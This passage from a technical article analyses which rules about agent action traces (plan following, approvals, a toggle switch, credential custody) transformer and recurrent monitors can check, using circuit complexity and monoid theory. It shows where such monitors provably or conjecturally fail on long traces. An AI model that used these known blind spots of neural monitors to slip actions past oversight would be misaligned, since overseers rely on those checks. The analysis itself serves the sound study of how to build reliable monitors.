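The ceiling is lower if attention can't average over many positions. In *unique hard attention*, an idealised version, each position takes the value from the single position with the highest score. This requires no sum over positions, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough and the ceiling is AC0. Extra precision doesn't raise it, because after one layer with one attention head, a position's vector depends on only two events and their positions. The vector therefore has only polynomially many possible values, and a short code can represent each one.

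Softmax attention with fixed precision also stays within AC0. With eight binary digits after the point, for example, at most 512 positions can have a weight that doesn't round to zero, and a constant-depth circuit without majority gates can count up to a fixed number.

These results are upper bounds, which show what transformers of a given kind can't do. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the two bounds for softmax attention "essentially tight", but the matching constructions use vectors that get longer with the input, whereas a deployed transformer's vectors have a fixed length. Transformers with unique hard attention can't recognize some AC0 languages even in theory. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that calling a task "easy" because of an upper bound means only that the bound doesn't rule it out. Showing that a transformer can follow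 a particular rule requires constructing one that does.

### Looking up the plan

The plan rule is context-sensitive and exhausted the recurrent network's memory, but it suits attention very well. If a *start* event at position $r$ separates the plan from the actions, the action at position $i$ should equal the plan item at position $j = i - r$, which a three-layer transformer can check.

In the first layer, every position attends to *start* and retrieves its position number $r$. If there is no earlier *start*, the event belongs to the plan and the network has nothing to check.

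In the second layer, each action computes $j = i - r$ and attends to position $j$. For this, the vector that encodes position $t$ includes the numbers $t$ and $t^2$. The key at position $t$ is $(t, t^2)$ and the query is $(2cj, -c)$ for some constant $c$, so the score is

$$2cjt - ct^2 = cj^2 - c(t-j)^2.$$

The term $cj^2$ is the same for every $t$, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining score is highest at $t = j$ and falls with the square of the distance from $j$. With $c = 10$, each neighbouring position gets a weight of about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, and position $j$ gets more than 99.99% of the total. The weighted average is therefore nearly identical to the value at position $j$. The small network after the attention step compares this average with the action and raises a flag if they differ.

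In the third layer, the last position attends to flagged positions, just as it would attend to a *revoke*. If any position is flagged, most of the attention weight goes there and the transformer rejects the input.

Suppose a sequence contains the plan *read, copy, send*, followed by *start* at position 4 and the actions *read, send*. The monitor compares the action at position 5 with position 1, and both are *read*. It then compares *send* at position 6 with *copy* at position 2 and raises a flag because they differ. If the agent continues after finishing the plan, the monitor compares its first extra action with *start*, which also counts as a mismatch.

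The largest numbers involved are a fixed multiple of $n^2$, so log precision is enough. The same three layers work for a plan of three items or 100,000 tokens. Unlike a stack, attention can retrieve the items in any order.

The plan rule is at the third level of the Chomsky hierarchy, but it is in AC0, the smallest of the three circuit classes. For each possible position of *start*, a circuit can compare all the pairs at once and combine the results with an AND gate. An OR gate then picks out the case that applies.

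### Counting approvals and button presses

The approval rule needs a running count, which a transformer can get by attending evenly to all events so far. Each approval has the value $+1$, each release $-1$, and everything else 0. The average at position $i$ is the number of approvals minus the number of releases, divided by $i$. On the trace *approve, release, release*, the averages are 1, 0 and $-1/3$, and the negative average indicates a violation. Another layer checks whether any position has a negative average. Altabaa and colleagues describe the same method, in which an attention head with query and key weights of zero returns the fraction of earlier positions that meet some condition.

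This needs log precision, because the average after a million events can be as small as one millionth. No transformer confined to AC0 can follow the rule at every length. If one could, we could use it to build an AC0 circuit for majority. The circuit would turn a string of bits into a trace by writing *approve* for every 1 on a first pass, then *release* for every 0 on a second. The trace is illegal exactly when the string has more zeros than ones.

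The approval rule is the nesting rule with only one kind of task, so the nesting rule isn't in AC0 either. It is in TC0, though, because a majority circuit can check it without simulating the stack step by step. The circuit counts the open tasks at each point, matches all the closing events in parallel, each with the most recent opening event at the same depth, and compares the kinds of task in each pair.

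The toggle rule depends on parity, which is also in TC0 but not in AC0. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that the AC0 bound rules parity out for unique hard attention. A majority circuit counts the presses and checks whether the total is one of the odd numbers up to $n$. A transformer can use the position numbers as a ready-made table of odd and even. Suppose the agent acts at position $i$, after $k$ presses. Even attention gives $k/i$, from which the next layer can form the score

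$$\frac{2(k+1)t - t^2}{i} = \frac{(k+1)^2 - (t-k-1)^2}{i}$$

for each position $t$. This is highest at $t = k+1$, and if the encoding of that position includes a bit for whether its number is odd, the transformer can read off whether $k$ is even. On *press, press, act*, the action comes after two presses and looks up position 3, which is odd, so the system is disarmed and the action is legal.

The scores differ by as little as $1/i$, which is too small for softmax to separate on a long trace, so this version assumes *average hard attention*. It gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or divides it evenly if several positions tie. It has the same TC0 upper bound as softmax attention at log precision.

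So a transformer can follow the toggle rule at every length, at least under this idealisation, but it must use a very different method from the three-state machine that flips back and forth.

### Following the credential

The custody rule has five accounts and six states, and the recurrent network in the previous section followed it at any length with 90 units. Counting, which a transformer can use for presses, is not enough here because the order of swaps matters. If account 1 holds the credential, swapping 1–3 and then 3–5 moves it to account 5, while swapping 3–5 and then 1–3 moves it to account 3. Both orders contain the same number of each kind of swap, so the counts do not determine which account holds the credential.

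A circuit of logarithmic depth can still follow the credential. It first combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, recording where each pair would move the credential from each of the five accounts. It then combines the pairs into groups of four, then eight, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The same method works for any finite-state machine, so all finite-state languages are in NC1.

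There are $5! = 120$ ways to rearrange five accounts, and swaps can produce all of them. These rearrangements form the permutation group $S_5$. Its *word problem* is to decide whether a sequence of rearrangements puts everything back where it started. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is *NC1-complete*, meaning that it is in NC1 and that a simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into it. A constant-depth circuit for the word problem would therefore give constant-depth circuits for all of NC1.

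Barrington's translation can be carried out with the credential. Let $\sigma$ be the rearrangement that moves the contents of account 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Four swaps produce it: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 1–5. Let $\tau$ be another such cycle, which moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. To compute "$x$ AND $y$" for two input bits, write a trace with four parts:

1. the swaps for $\sigma$ if $x$ is 1, otherwise nothing;
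2. the swaps for $\tau$ if $y$ is 1, otherwise nothing;
3. the swaps that undo $\sigma$ if $x$ is 1, otherwise nothing;
4. the swaps that undo $\tau$ if $y$ is 1, otherwise nothing.

If only $x$ is 1, the trace carries out $\sigma$ and undoes it, so the credential ends up back in account 1. The same happens with $\tau$ if only $y$ is 1. But if both are 1, $\tau$ comes between $\sigma$ and its reversal, and they no longer cancel. Together, the steps form a new cycle that moves 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, so the credential ends up in account 3. A signature by account 1 at the end of the trace is therefore illegal exactly when $x$ and $y$ are both 1.

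Since the result is again a cycle through all five accounts, it can replace $\sigma$ or $\tau$ in a larger formula once the accounts are relabelled. NOT only requires adding a fixed cycle at the end, and AND and NOT together can express OR. Each level of the formula makes the trace about four times as long, so a circuit of depth $k\log_2 n$ becomes a trace of about $4^{k\log_2 n} = n^{2k}$ cycles, which is polynomial in $n$. Five is the smallest number of accounts for which this works.

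If a log-precision transformer followed the custody rule at every length, then by the simulation argument a family of TC0 circuits could do the same. That family could solve any NC1 problem once it was translated into swaps and a signature was added, so TC0 would equal NC1. Therefore, if the two classes differ, every log-precision transformer makes a mistake on some custody trace, whatever its weights. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) places tasks of this kind, among which it counts tracking chess moves and evaluating programs, "strictly outside" what transformers can express, but that holds only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

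The theorem also does not give a trace length at which a transformer must fail. Given the conjecture, it rules out only a single network that is right at all lengths. A transformer can imitate the pairwise method if each position holds the combined effect of the most recent swaps, and the number of swaps covered doubles with each layer. Twenty such layers cover about a million swaps, and current models have more than twenty layers.

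### Two scales

The table compares the plan, approval, nesting, toggle and custody rules. The revocation rule is easy on both scales because it is finite-state and in AC0.

| Rule | Chomsky class | Circuit class | How a circuit can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Context-sensitive | AC0 | Compares all pairs of matching positions at once |
| Approval | Context-free | TC0, not AC0 | Counts approvals and releases |
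| Nesting | Context-free | TC0, not AC0 | Counts open tasks, then pairs up events |
| Toggle | Finite-state | TC0, not AC0 | Counts presses |
| Custody | Finite-state | NC1-complete | Combines neighbouring swaps over $\log n$ rounds |

For the five rules in the table, the order of difficulty for a constant-depth circuit is nearly the reverse of the Chomsky order. The rule at the highest Chomsky level is the easiest, and one at the lowest level is the hardest. The fixed-precision recurrent network shows the opposite pattern, since it can track the credential indefinitely but runs out of memory for a long plan.

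A log-precision transformer does have a ceiling on the Chomsky hierarchy, which is the context-sensitive level. Every TC0 language can be recognised with logarithmic working memory, so a linear-bounded machine can recognise it too. All seven example rules are at or below this ceiling, so the third premise of the argument from class to error is true of transformers but excludes none of the rules. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer can be unable to follow a rule that is far below the ceiling.

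Kolaitis and Sengupta conclude that circuit complexity is a better scale for transformers than the Chomsky hierarchy. They think the hierarchy suits models that move explicitly from one state to the next, such as recurrent networks, whereas a transformer is a stack of parallel operations with a fixed depth. The plan and custody rules support this conclusion.

The Chomsky hierarchy still has some use, because the circuit classes give only upper bounds for a transformer of fixed size, whereas automata theory sometimes gives an exact answer. Kolaitis and Sengupta themselves report a result by Yang, Chiang and Angluin that masked transformers with unique hard attention and no position encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages, a subclass of the finite-state languages. Even the result about the custody rule starts from the rule's finite-state machine, because the way the swaps permute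 the machine's states makes the rule hard.

The Chomsky class is also informative about monitors that aren't neural networks. A developer can learn from it that a six-state program can check custody without error, which isn't obvious from the label "NC1-complete".

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of transformers, including AC0, TC0 and the star-free languages, and found that none explained all the successes and failures in their experiments. The theories' predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than their predictions that it is easy.

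### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

Most theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1, but as of early December 2026 this appears unproven. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems that was current on 10 August, lists the question as open and describes how close the known techniques come. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that a depth-$d$ majority circuit needs about $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits, with $c \approx 2.41$. At depth 4 this is $n^{1.03}$, or only roughly 1.5 million wires for a million bits.

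Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a small improvement on such a bound would be enough to separate TC0 from NC1, even though a separation requires showing that no polynomial number of gates is enough. The improvement would be a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, with $c$ as close to 1 as one likes.

One obstacle is the *natural proofs* barrier. Many proofs that a function has no small circuits rely on an easily checked property that most functions have and functions with small circuits lack. Such a property would also distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which cryptographers design to look random. TC0 circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe are pseudorandom. If they are right, no proof of this type can show that a problem lies outside TC0.

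The status of TC0 versus NC1 needs a recent date because AI systems have been settling problems in neighbouring areas very quickly. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science on 7 October, and TC0 versus NC1 is not among them. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs end with diagonalisation, an old technique that should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

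The method may not extend to TC0. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that the result doesn't supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. A later post, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), explains that proving P ≠ NP would require showing, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails, a difficulty that applies here too.

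Another November result is directly about ordinary circuits. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved that deciding whether all items in a list are different requires circuits of size $n$ times a power of $\log n$. This doesn't separate TC0 from NC1 either, since a constant-depth circuit can solve the problem by comparing all pairs of items.

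Altabaa and colleagues, writing in the autumn of 2026, still treat the separation of TC0 from NC1 as a conjecture. It is probably true, but Aaronson mentions that AI systems had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely used assumption about what computers cannot do quickly. That is a further reason not to treat the conjecture as a theorem. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, constant-depth circuits for the custody rule would exist, but it would still be unknown whether a transformer with fixed-length vectors could follow the rule.

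Some limits on transformers don't depend on any conjecture. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer transformer*, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu consider a task where the input contains tables for several functions and the network must apply them in turn to a starting value. They prove that a masked transformer with $L$ layers can compose $L$ functions only if its vectors grow as some power of the input length. With one more layer, exponentially smaller vectors are enough. A monitor would face a task like this if it had to trace a request through a series of long forwarding tables.

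The proof depends on the mask, which stops earlier positions from using later ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a similar bound for unmasked transformers would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough. The theorem also requires tables that grow with the input. It does not apply to the custody rule, where every swap acts on the same five accounts, so the case against a transformer there still depends on the conjecture.

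## Four grades of finite-state rule

The revocation, mode and toggle rules each need a machine with exactly three states, so they rank as equally easy under both the Chomsky hierarchy and the Myhill–Nerode count. But of the three, only the toggle rule requires majority gates in a constant-depth circuit. The difference comes from how events move the machine between its states. Classifying these movements algebraically sorts the finite-state rules into four grades, which fit neural networks much better than the hierarchy does.

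### Events as functions

Each event acts on a machine as a function from states to states. A sequence of events also acts as a function, which applies the events' functions in order. The empty sequence leaves every state unchanged. The functions that a machine's traces produce form a *monoid*, which is a set with an identity element and an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. There are only $3^3 = 27$ functions from three states to three states, so the monoid of a three-state machine is always finite.

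The toggle rule's monoid contains seven of the 27. The table gives the shortest trace that produces each one and omits the state "broken", which no event can change.

| Trace | From "disarmed" | From "armed" | Repeating the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | disarmed | armed | changes nothing |
| press | armed | disarmed | alternates forever |
| act | disarmed | broken | changes nothing more |
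| press, act | broken | disarmed | always leads to "broken" |
| act, press | armed | broken | always leads to "broken" |
| press, act, press | broken | armed | changes nothing more |
| act, press, act | broken | broken | changes nothing more |

Every other trace has the same effect as one of these. For instance, *press, press, act* has the same effect as *act*, because two presses cancel out. Traces with the same effect can replace each other anywhere in a longer trace without changing the verdict.

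An element $x$ settles if $x^{n+1} = x^n$ for some $n$, meaning that after enough repetitions one more makes no difference. Six of the seven elements settle, but *press* does not, because another press still changes the state no matter how many came before. The mode rule's monoid has six elements, and all of them settle. Once a command has set the mode to read-only, repeating it has no effect.

The same algebra applies to recurrent networks, because their updates are also functions on states. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that a network can recognise a language only if the language's monoid *divides* the monoid of the network's updates. That is, one can obtain the language's monoid by taking part of the network's monoid and treating some elements of that part as equal.

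### Building machines from simple parts

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a *cascade* of very simple machines can imitate any finite-state machine. In a cascade, each part receives the event together with the present states of the parts before it, and no information flows back. *The Krohn-Rhodes Theorem and Local Divisors* (2011) calls the theory the closest thing to a Jordan–Hölder theorem for such structures. The Jordan–Hölder theorem splits finite groups into simple groups, much as whole numbers split into primes. (A group is a monoid in which every element has another that undoes it, as a second press undoes the first.)

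There are four kinds of part:

- A *write-once bit* starts at 0, and an event can set it to 1 permanently.
- An *overwrite register* holds one of two values. An event can set it to either value, whatever it held before, or leave it alone.
- A *counter modulo a prime* $p$ adds numbers and starts again from 0 when it reaches $p$.
- A *non-commutative simple group* is a collection of reversible changes whose order matters and which does not split into smaller groups.

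The write-once bit is a special case of the overwrite register, so the theorem doesn't need to list it separately. According to *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), a machine with $q$ states needs at most $2^q$ parts, if each part may be any machine in which every event either permutes the states or sends them all to the same state.

The toggle rule needs only a counter modulo 2, which records whether the number of presses is odd or even, and a write-once bit, which records whether the agent has ever acted while that number was odd.

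Counters can handle some changes whose order matters, as in custody with only three accounts. The accounts are numbered 0, 1 and 2, $c$ is the sum of the two numbers in a swap, and all arithmetic is modulo 3. A swap then moves the credential from account $x$ to account $c - x$. For example, a swap of 0 and 1 leaves a credential at account 2 where it is, since $1 - 2 = -1$, which is 2 modulo 3. One counter records whether the number of earlier swaps is odd or even. A second counter, $y$, starts at 0 and adds $c$ if that number is odd or subtracts $c$ if it is even. If the credential starts at account 0, its holder is account $y$ after an even number of swaps and account $-y$ after an odd number.

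Tracking swaps among four accounts takes three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3, but this method fails for five accounts. Of the 120 ways to rearrange five accounts, 60 result from an even number of swaps. These 60 form the smallest non-commutative simple group, which no cascade of counters and registers can simulate.

### The grades

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) uses the parts to define four grades of difficulty and compares each to a kind of assignment in a computer program. Each grade includes the ones above it in the table.

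| Grade | Parts it allows | Assignment in a program | Example rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Write-once bits | Set a constant once | Revocation |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite registers | Give a variable a new value | Mode |
| Soluble | Overwrite registers and counters modulo primes | Add a number to a variable | Toggle |
| General | All | Swap two variables | Custody |

Each grade can also be defined without cascades. A monoid $M$ is *r-trivial* if $xM = yM$ only when $x = y$, where $xM$ is the set of effects reachable from $x$ by adding more events. So once further events have changed an effect, no later events can restore it. Equivalently, the smallest machine for the rule never returns to a state it has left (Li and Cotterell, 2025, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*). The revocation rule's machine can only go from "consent given" to "revoked" to "broken",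 but the mode rule's machine can go back and forth between "read-only" and "read-write", so its monoid is not r-trivial.

A monoid is *aperiodic* if all its elements settle. Its languages are also called *star-free*, after the star that stands for "any number of repetitions" in regular expressions. A star-free expression uses only single symbols, union, concatenation and complement, and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1965 that such expressions describe exactly the aperiodic languages. To write the mode rule this way, let $\Sigma^*$ be the set of all traces (the star here is only notation, since this set is the complement of the empty set). Let $N$ be the complement of $\Sigma^*\,\textit{read-write}\;\Sigma^*$, which leaves the traces without a read-write command. The illegal traces are then

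$$N\,\textit{write}\;\Sigma^* \;\cup\; \Sigma^*\,\textit{read-only}\;N\,\textit{write}\;\Sigma^*,$$

and the legal ones are the complement. The nesting rule also becomes star-free if there is a limit on depth.

A monoid is *soluble* if every group inside it splits into counters modulo primes. In the toggle rule's monoid, *press* and the empty trace form a group that is a counter modulo 2. The custody rule's monoid has 146 elements, and 120 of them form the group of all rearrangements of five accounts. That group is not soluble, so custody belongs to the general grade. With four accounts, the rule's monoid would be soluble.

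### Which networks can follow which grade

The table shows where several kinds of layer fall within the finite-state rules. All the results are about what some choice of weights can do at every trace length.

| Layer | Precision | Other assumptions | Finite-state rules it can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Fixed | No position encodings | r-trivial, or up to star-free, depending on rounding |
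| Softmax attention | Fixed, but higher inside attention sums | None | Some star-free rules, but not all |
| Unique hard attention | Finitely many values | No position encodings | Exactly the star-free ones |
| Average hard attention | Log | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Exactly the soluble ones |
| Softmax attention | Log | TC0 ≠ NC1 | At most the soluble ones |
| Gated DeltaNet, non-negative eigenvalues | Fixed | None | All star-free ones and some others |
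| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Fixed | A fixed prefix before the trace | All |

#### Softmax attention with fixed precision

Li and Cotterell proved that fixed-precision softmax transformers recognise exactly the r-trivial languages if they have no position encodings and each position attends only to strictly earlier ones. These transformers can detect whether an event has ever happened, but this is difficult because small attention weights round to zero. For example, a head with eight bits after the binary point would stop finding revocations after the 512th.

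The solution uses two attention steps. The first looks for earlier revocations, and the network marks each revocation for which this step finds one. The network marks at most 512 revocations, because the first step fails for all later ones. The second step looks for marked revocations, which are never too numerous to find. At every point after the first revocation, at least one of the two steps detects that a revocation has occurred. But no such transformer can always determine which of two repeatable events happened last, so none can follow the mode rule.

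Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, found that this result depends on how the computer rounds. They treat attention as a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the weighted values, the denominator is the sum of the weights, and the computer updates both from left to right. In half precision, a denominator that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048, as an LSTM's counter does. The numerator may be much closer to zero, where representable numbers are closer together, so a token that leaves the denominator stuck can still change the numerator from 0 to 1.

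If the network ignores every event too small to change the denominator, its memory can never return to an earlier state, because each change increases a denominator. The r-trivial limit then holds. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, however, a later event with the value −1 can return the numerator to 0, which makes the memory rewritable and raises the limit to the star-free languages. It is less certain whether transformers can reach all of them, because the matching construction assumes that the maps inside and between layers can be arbitrary functions.

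No choice of weights lets such a transformer exceed the star-free limit. Once the denominator has stopped growing, adding the same amount to two numerators never reverses their order, even with rounding. Repeating an event therefore moves a numerator in only one direction until it stops changing. It can't follow the toggle rule, which requires each press to undo the one before.

These theorems leave out position encodings because the algebra works only if an event acts the same way wherever it occurs. If an event's effect depends on its position number, two traces with the same effect are no longer interchangeable.

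#### Hard attention

Unique hard attention, which reads a single position at a time, can follow the mode rule. Each attempt to write attends to the latest mode command, and a second layer checks whether that command was the wrong one for any attempt. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that unique hard attention can follow every star-free rule and no others. They assume that there are no position encodings and that a position can't attend to itself.

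If positions can attend to themselves, as in standard transformers, the network can no longer tell one event from two identical events in a row. It can still check the mode rule, because immediately repeating any of that rule's events makes no difference, but it could not check a rule that requires two consecutive approvals.

Yang and colleagues also found that no fixed number of layers is enough for all star-free rules. One of their examples could represent a lockout rule triggered by $k$ failed logins with no successful login in between, regardless of unrelated events. Detecting this takes $k$ layers. Position encodings that repeat after a fixed number of positions extend the class slightly, to all finite-state languages in AC0. The network can then check whether the total number of events is even, since that depends only on the last position, but it still can't check whether the number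 of presses is even.

Average hard attention with log precision can count. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that it can follow every soluble rule. The construction builds each part of the cascade separately and stacks the results. An overwrite register takes one layer, which retrieves the latest relevant event. A counter modulo $p$ takes eight. Attention counts how often each number from 1 to $p - 1$ has occurred, seven layers reduce these counts modulo $p$, and the rest of the network combines them. A cascade of $k$ parts, $r$ of them counters, therefore takes $k + 7r$ layers, which is 9 for the toggle rule, 17 for custody with three accounts and 33 for custody with four.

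The converse depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. David Barrington and colleagues proved in 1992 that, if they do, the finite-state languages in TC0 are exactly the soluble ones. These transformers recognize only languages in TC0, so they would then be unable to recognize custody with five accounts, which is NC1-complete.

An intermediate case is a softmax transformer with fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. Its finite-state languages are a strict subset of the star-free ones, but it can also count in ways that no finite-state machine can. As Altabaa and colleagues point out for C-RASP, an equivalent programming language, this makes it incomparable in power with a star-free recogniser.

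### Gated DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues

An LSTM can follow any finite-state rule, but training one is slow. Mishra and colleagues explain that the non-linear function in each update forces the computer to process the sequence one step at a time. A linear recurrence lacks that function, so the computer can combine updates in pairs and work in parallel. *Gated DeltaNet* is a layer of this type. Its state is a matrix $S$, which it updates by

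$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

Here $k_t$ is a key vector of length 1, $v_t$ is a value vector, and $\alpha_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that can shrink the whole state. In the examples below, $\alpha_t = 1$. The matrix in brackets multiplies the state's component along $k_t$ by $1 - \beta_t$ and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. These multipliers, $1 - \beta_t$ and 1, are the matrix's *eigenvalues*.

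When $\beta_t = 0$, the layer ignores the event. When $\beta_t = 1$, it erases what it had stored under the key and writes the new value, so it acts as an overwrite register. A stack of these layers can simulate any cascade of registers, so it can follow every star-free rule.

With $\beta_t = 2$, the eigenvalue is −1 and the layer reverses the sign of what it has stored. This is enough for the toggle rule, since each press changes 1 to −1 or back. For the custody rule, let the state be a column of five numbers, with a 1 for the account that holds the credential and 0 for the others. For a swap of accounts $i$ and $j$, the key has $1/\sqrt{2}$ in place $i$, $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in place $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $I - 2kk^\top$ then exchanges entries $i$ and $j$ and leaves the others unchanged. In exact arithmetic, one layer can therefore follow any number of swaps, and another can record whether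 the wrong account has ever signed.

The state starts at zero, so a fixed symbol before the trace has to write the first 1. William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2026 that fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet can follow every finite-state rule if $\beta_t$ may go up to 2. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, their proof also relies on a fixed prefix. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture, unlike the negative result for transformers.

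If $\beta_t$ can't exceed 1, no eigenvalue is negative. Each press then shrinks part of the state or leaves it unchanged, and repeated presses make the state approach a limit. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that linear recurrences with only non-negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity, and Mishra and colleagues repeat this conclusion. The proof assumes exact arithmetic.

The November 2026 paper corrects this with a counterexample that depends on rounding. Suppose that all numbers are multiples of 1/25 and that the computer rounds every product to the nearest one. For each press, let the key be $(-3/5,\ 4/5)$ with $\beta = 1$ and a value of zero, so that the state is multiplied by

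$$I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}16 & 12\\ 12 & 9\end{pmatrix}.$$

In units of 1/25, let the state start at $(9, 8)$. At the first press, the products for the first entry are 5.76 and 3.84, which round to 6 and 4 and add up to 10. Those for the second entry are 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 4 and 3 and add up to 7, so the state is now $(10, 7)$. The next press gives $6 + 3 = 9$ and $5 + 3 = 8$, which returns the state to $(9, 8)$. The difference between the two entries alternates between 1 and 3, so the next step can compute from it whether the number of presses is odd. Without rounding, the state would move to $(9.6,\ 7.2)$ at the first press and stay there.

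This counterexample depends on when the computer rounds. If the computer added the exact products and rounded only the sum, the state would go to $(10, 7)$ at the first press and stay there. The counterexample refutes the claim that positive eigenvalues can never produce a periodic result, but it doesn't show that a layer on real hardware would behave this way.

Linear recurrences in general can behave periodically even without rounding and with only non-negative eigenvalues. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, event *a* adds the second number to the first, and event *b* subtracts the first from the second. Both updates have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but six rounds of *a* followed by *b* return the pair $(1, 0)$ to its starting value. Gated DeltaNet can't perform either update in a single step, because its matrices, apart from the gate, always have the form $I - \beta kk^\top$.

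The type of number matters for other linear layers too. Nowak and colleagues, in their paper on recurrent models, consider state-space models in which each entry of the state has its own multiplier. These models can't count modulo any even number in floating-point arithmetic, but they can count modulo every even number with unsigned integers, which wrap around to 0 after their maximum.

### Open placements

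The exact position of Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues is still unsettled. One sentence in the November paper limits it to aperiodic rules, but the paper's theorem contradicts that. The paper leaves open whether such layers could count modulo every prime at higher precision. If they could, a hybrid of these layers and log-precision softmax attention could follow every soluble rule.

For log-precision softmax attention on its own, only the upper bound is known. The construction for soluble rules uses average hard attention, whereas softmax always leaves some weight on positions with lower scores. Nobody has shown that softmax can follow every soluble rule despite this.

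## What trained networks learn

The constructions so far show that suitable weights exist, but in practice a network gets its weights from training. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the errors on a set of examples. A rule is *representable* by an architecture if some setting of the weights makes the network follow it, and *learnable* if training finds such a setting. Learnability also depends on the examples and the training method.

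Training can fail in two ways to teach a network a rule that it could represent. It may never fit the examples, or it may find weights that fit them but give wrong answers on longer traces, which is a failure of length generalisation. Theorems about classes cover only what a network can represent, so experiments are needed to find out whether a rule's class predicts the result of training.

### The Chomsky hierarchy as a prediction

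In 2022 Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, of which four were regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. Each task was to turn an input string into an output string, for example by reversing it. A task's level is that of the simplest kind of machine that can solve it. They avoided yes-or-no recognition because learning to recognise a language also requires examples of strings outside it, and there is no general way to construct a sufficient finite set of those.

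The networks were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score is the average percentage of output symbols a network got right on the longer strings, and 90% counted as success. The table shows the best score from ten random starting points for four of the tasks. Guessing would score 20% on bucket sort and 50% on the others.

| Task | Level | Simple recurrent | With a stack | With a tape | LSTM | Transformer |
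|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

The simple recurrent network solved all four regular tasks and none of the other eleven, as the hierarchy predicts. Adding a stack let it solve three of the four context-free tasks, and adding a tape let it solve four of the seven context-sensitive ones as well. Delétang and colleagues found that the internal states of a recurrent network trained on parity formed four clusters, much like the states of a small finite-state machine. The LSTM solved the regular tasks and bucket sort, which requires only counting how often each symbol occurs.

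The transformer solved only two tasks, bucket sort at the highest level and, at the lowest, a regular task that amounts to comparing the first and last symbols. It failed to duplicate strings, although this needs much the same lookup as the plan rule, for which three layers are enough. The failure illustrates the gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the position encodings, which take on values at longer lengths that did not occur in training. The first layer's activity looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at 150.

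"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" limits its claims to the tasks and training methods it tested. An architecture might still solve some harder task or fail at some easier one. A failure meant only that training had found no suitable weights, and success at length 500 did not prove that a network would be right at every length. The scoring is also lenient for judging exact monitors, because it gives credit for partly correct outputs. A transformer that scores 91.9% on bucket sort gets about 8 in every 100 symbols wrong on average, so almost every long output could contain an error. The reported scores come from the best of ten networks, so a developer who trains only one may get a worse result.

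### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues made a broader comparison in October 2026. They worked out which of 19 tasks should be easy or hard under each of seven theories of transformers, then tested the tasks in three ways.

- For *in-distribution learning*, they trained four-layer transformers on inputs of one size, between 8 and 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size.
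- For *length generalisation*, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding with five random starts each.
- For *pretrained models*, they gave the tasks to five language models, including GPT-5, with written reasoning turned off and sizes up to 128.

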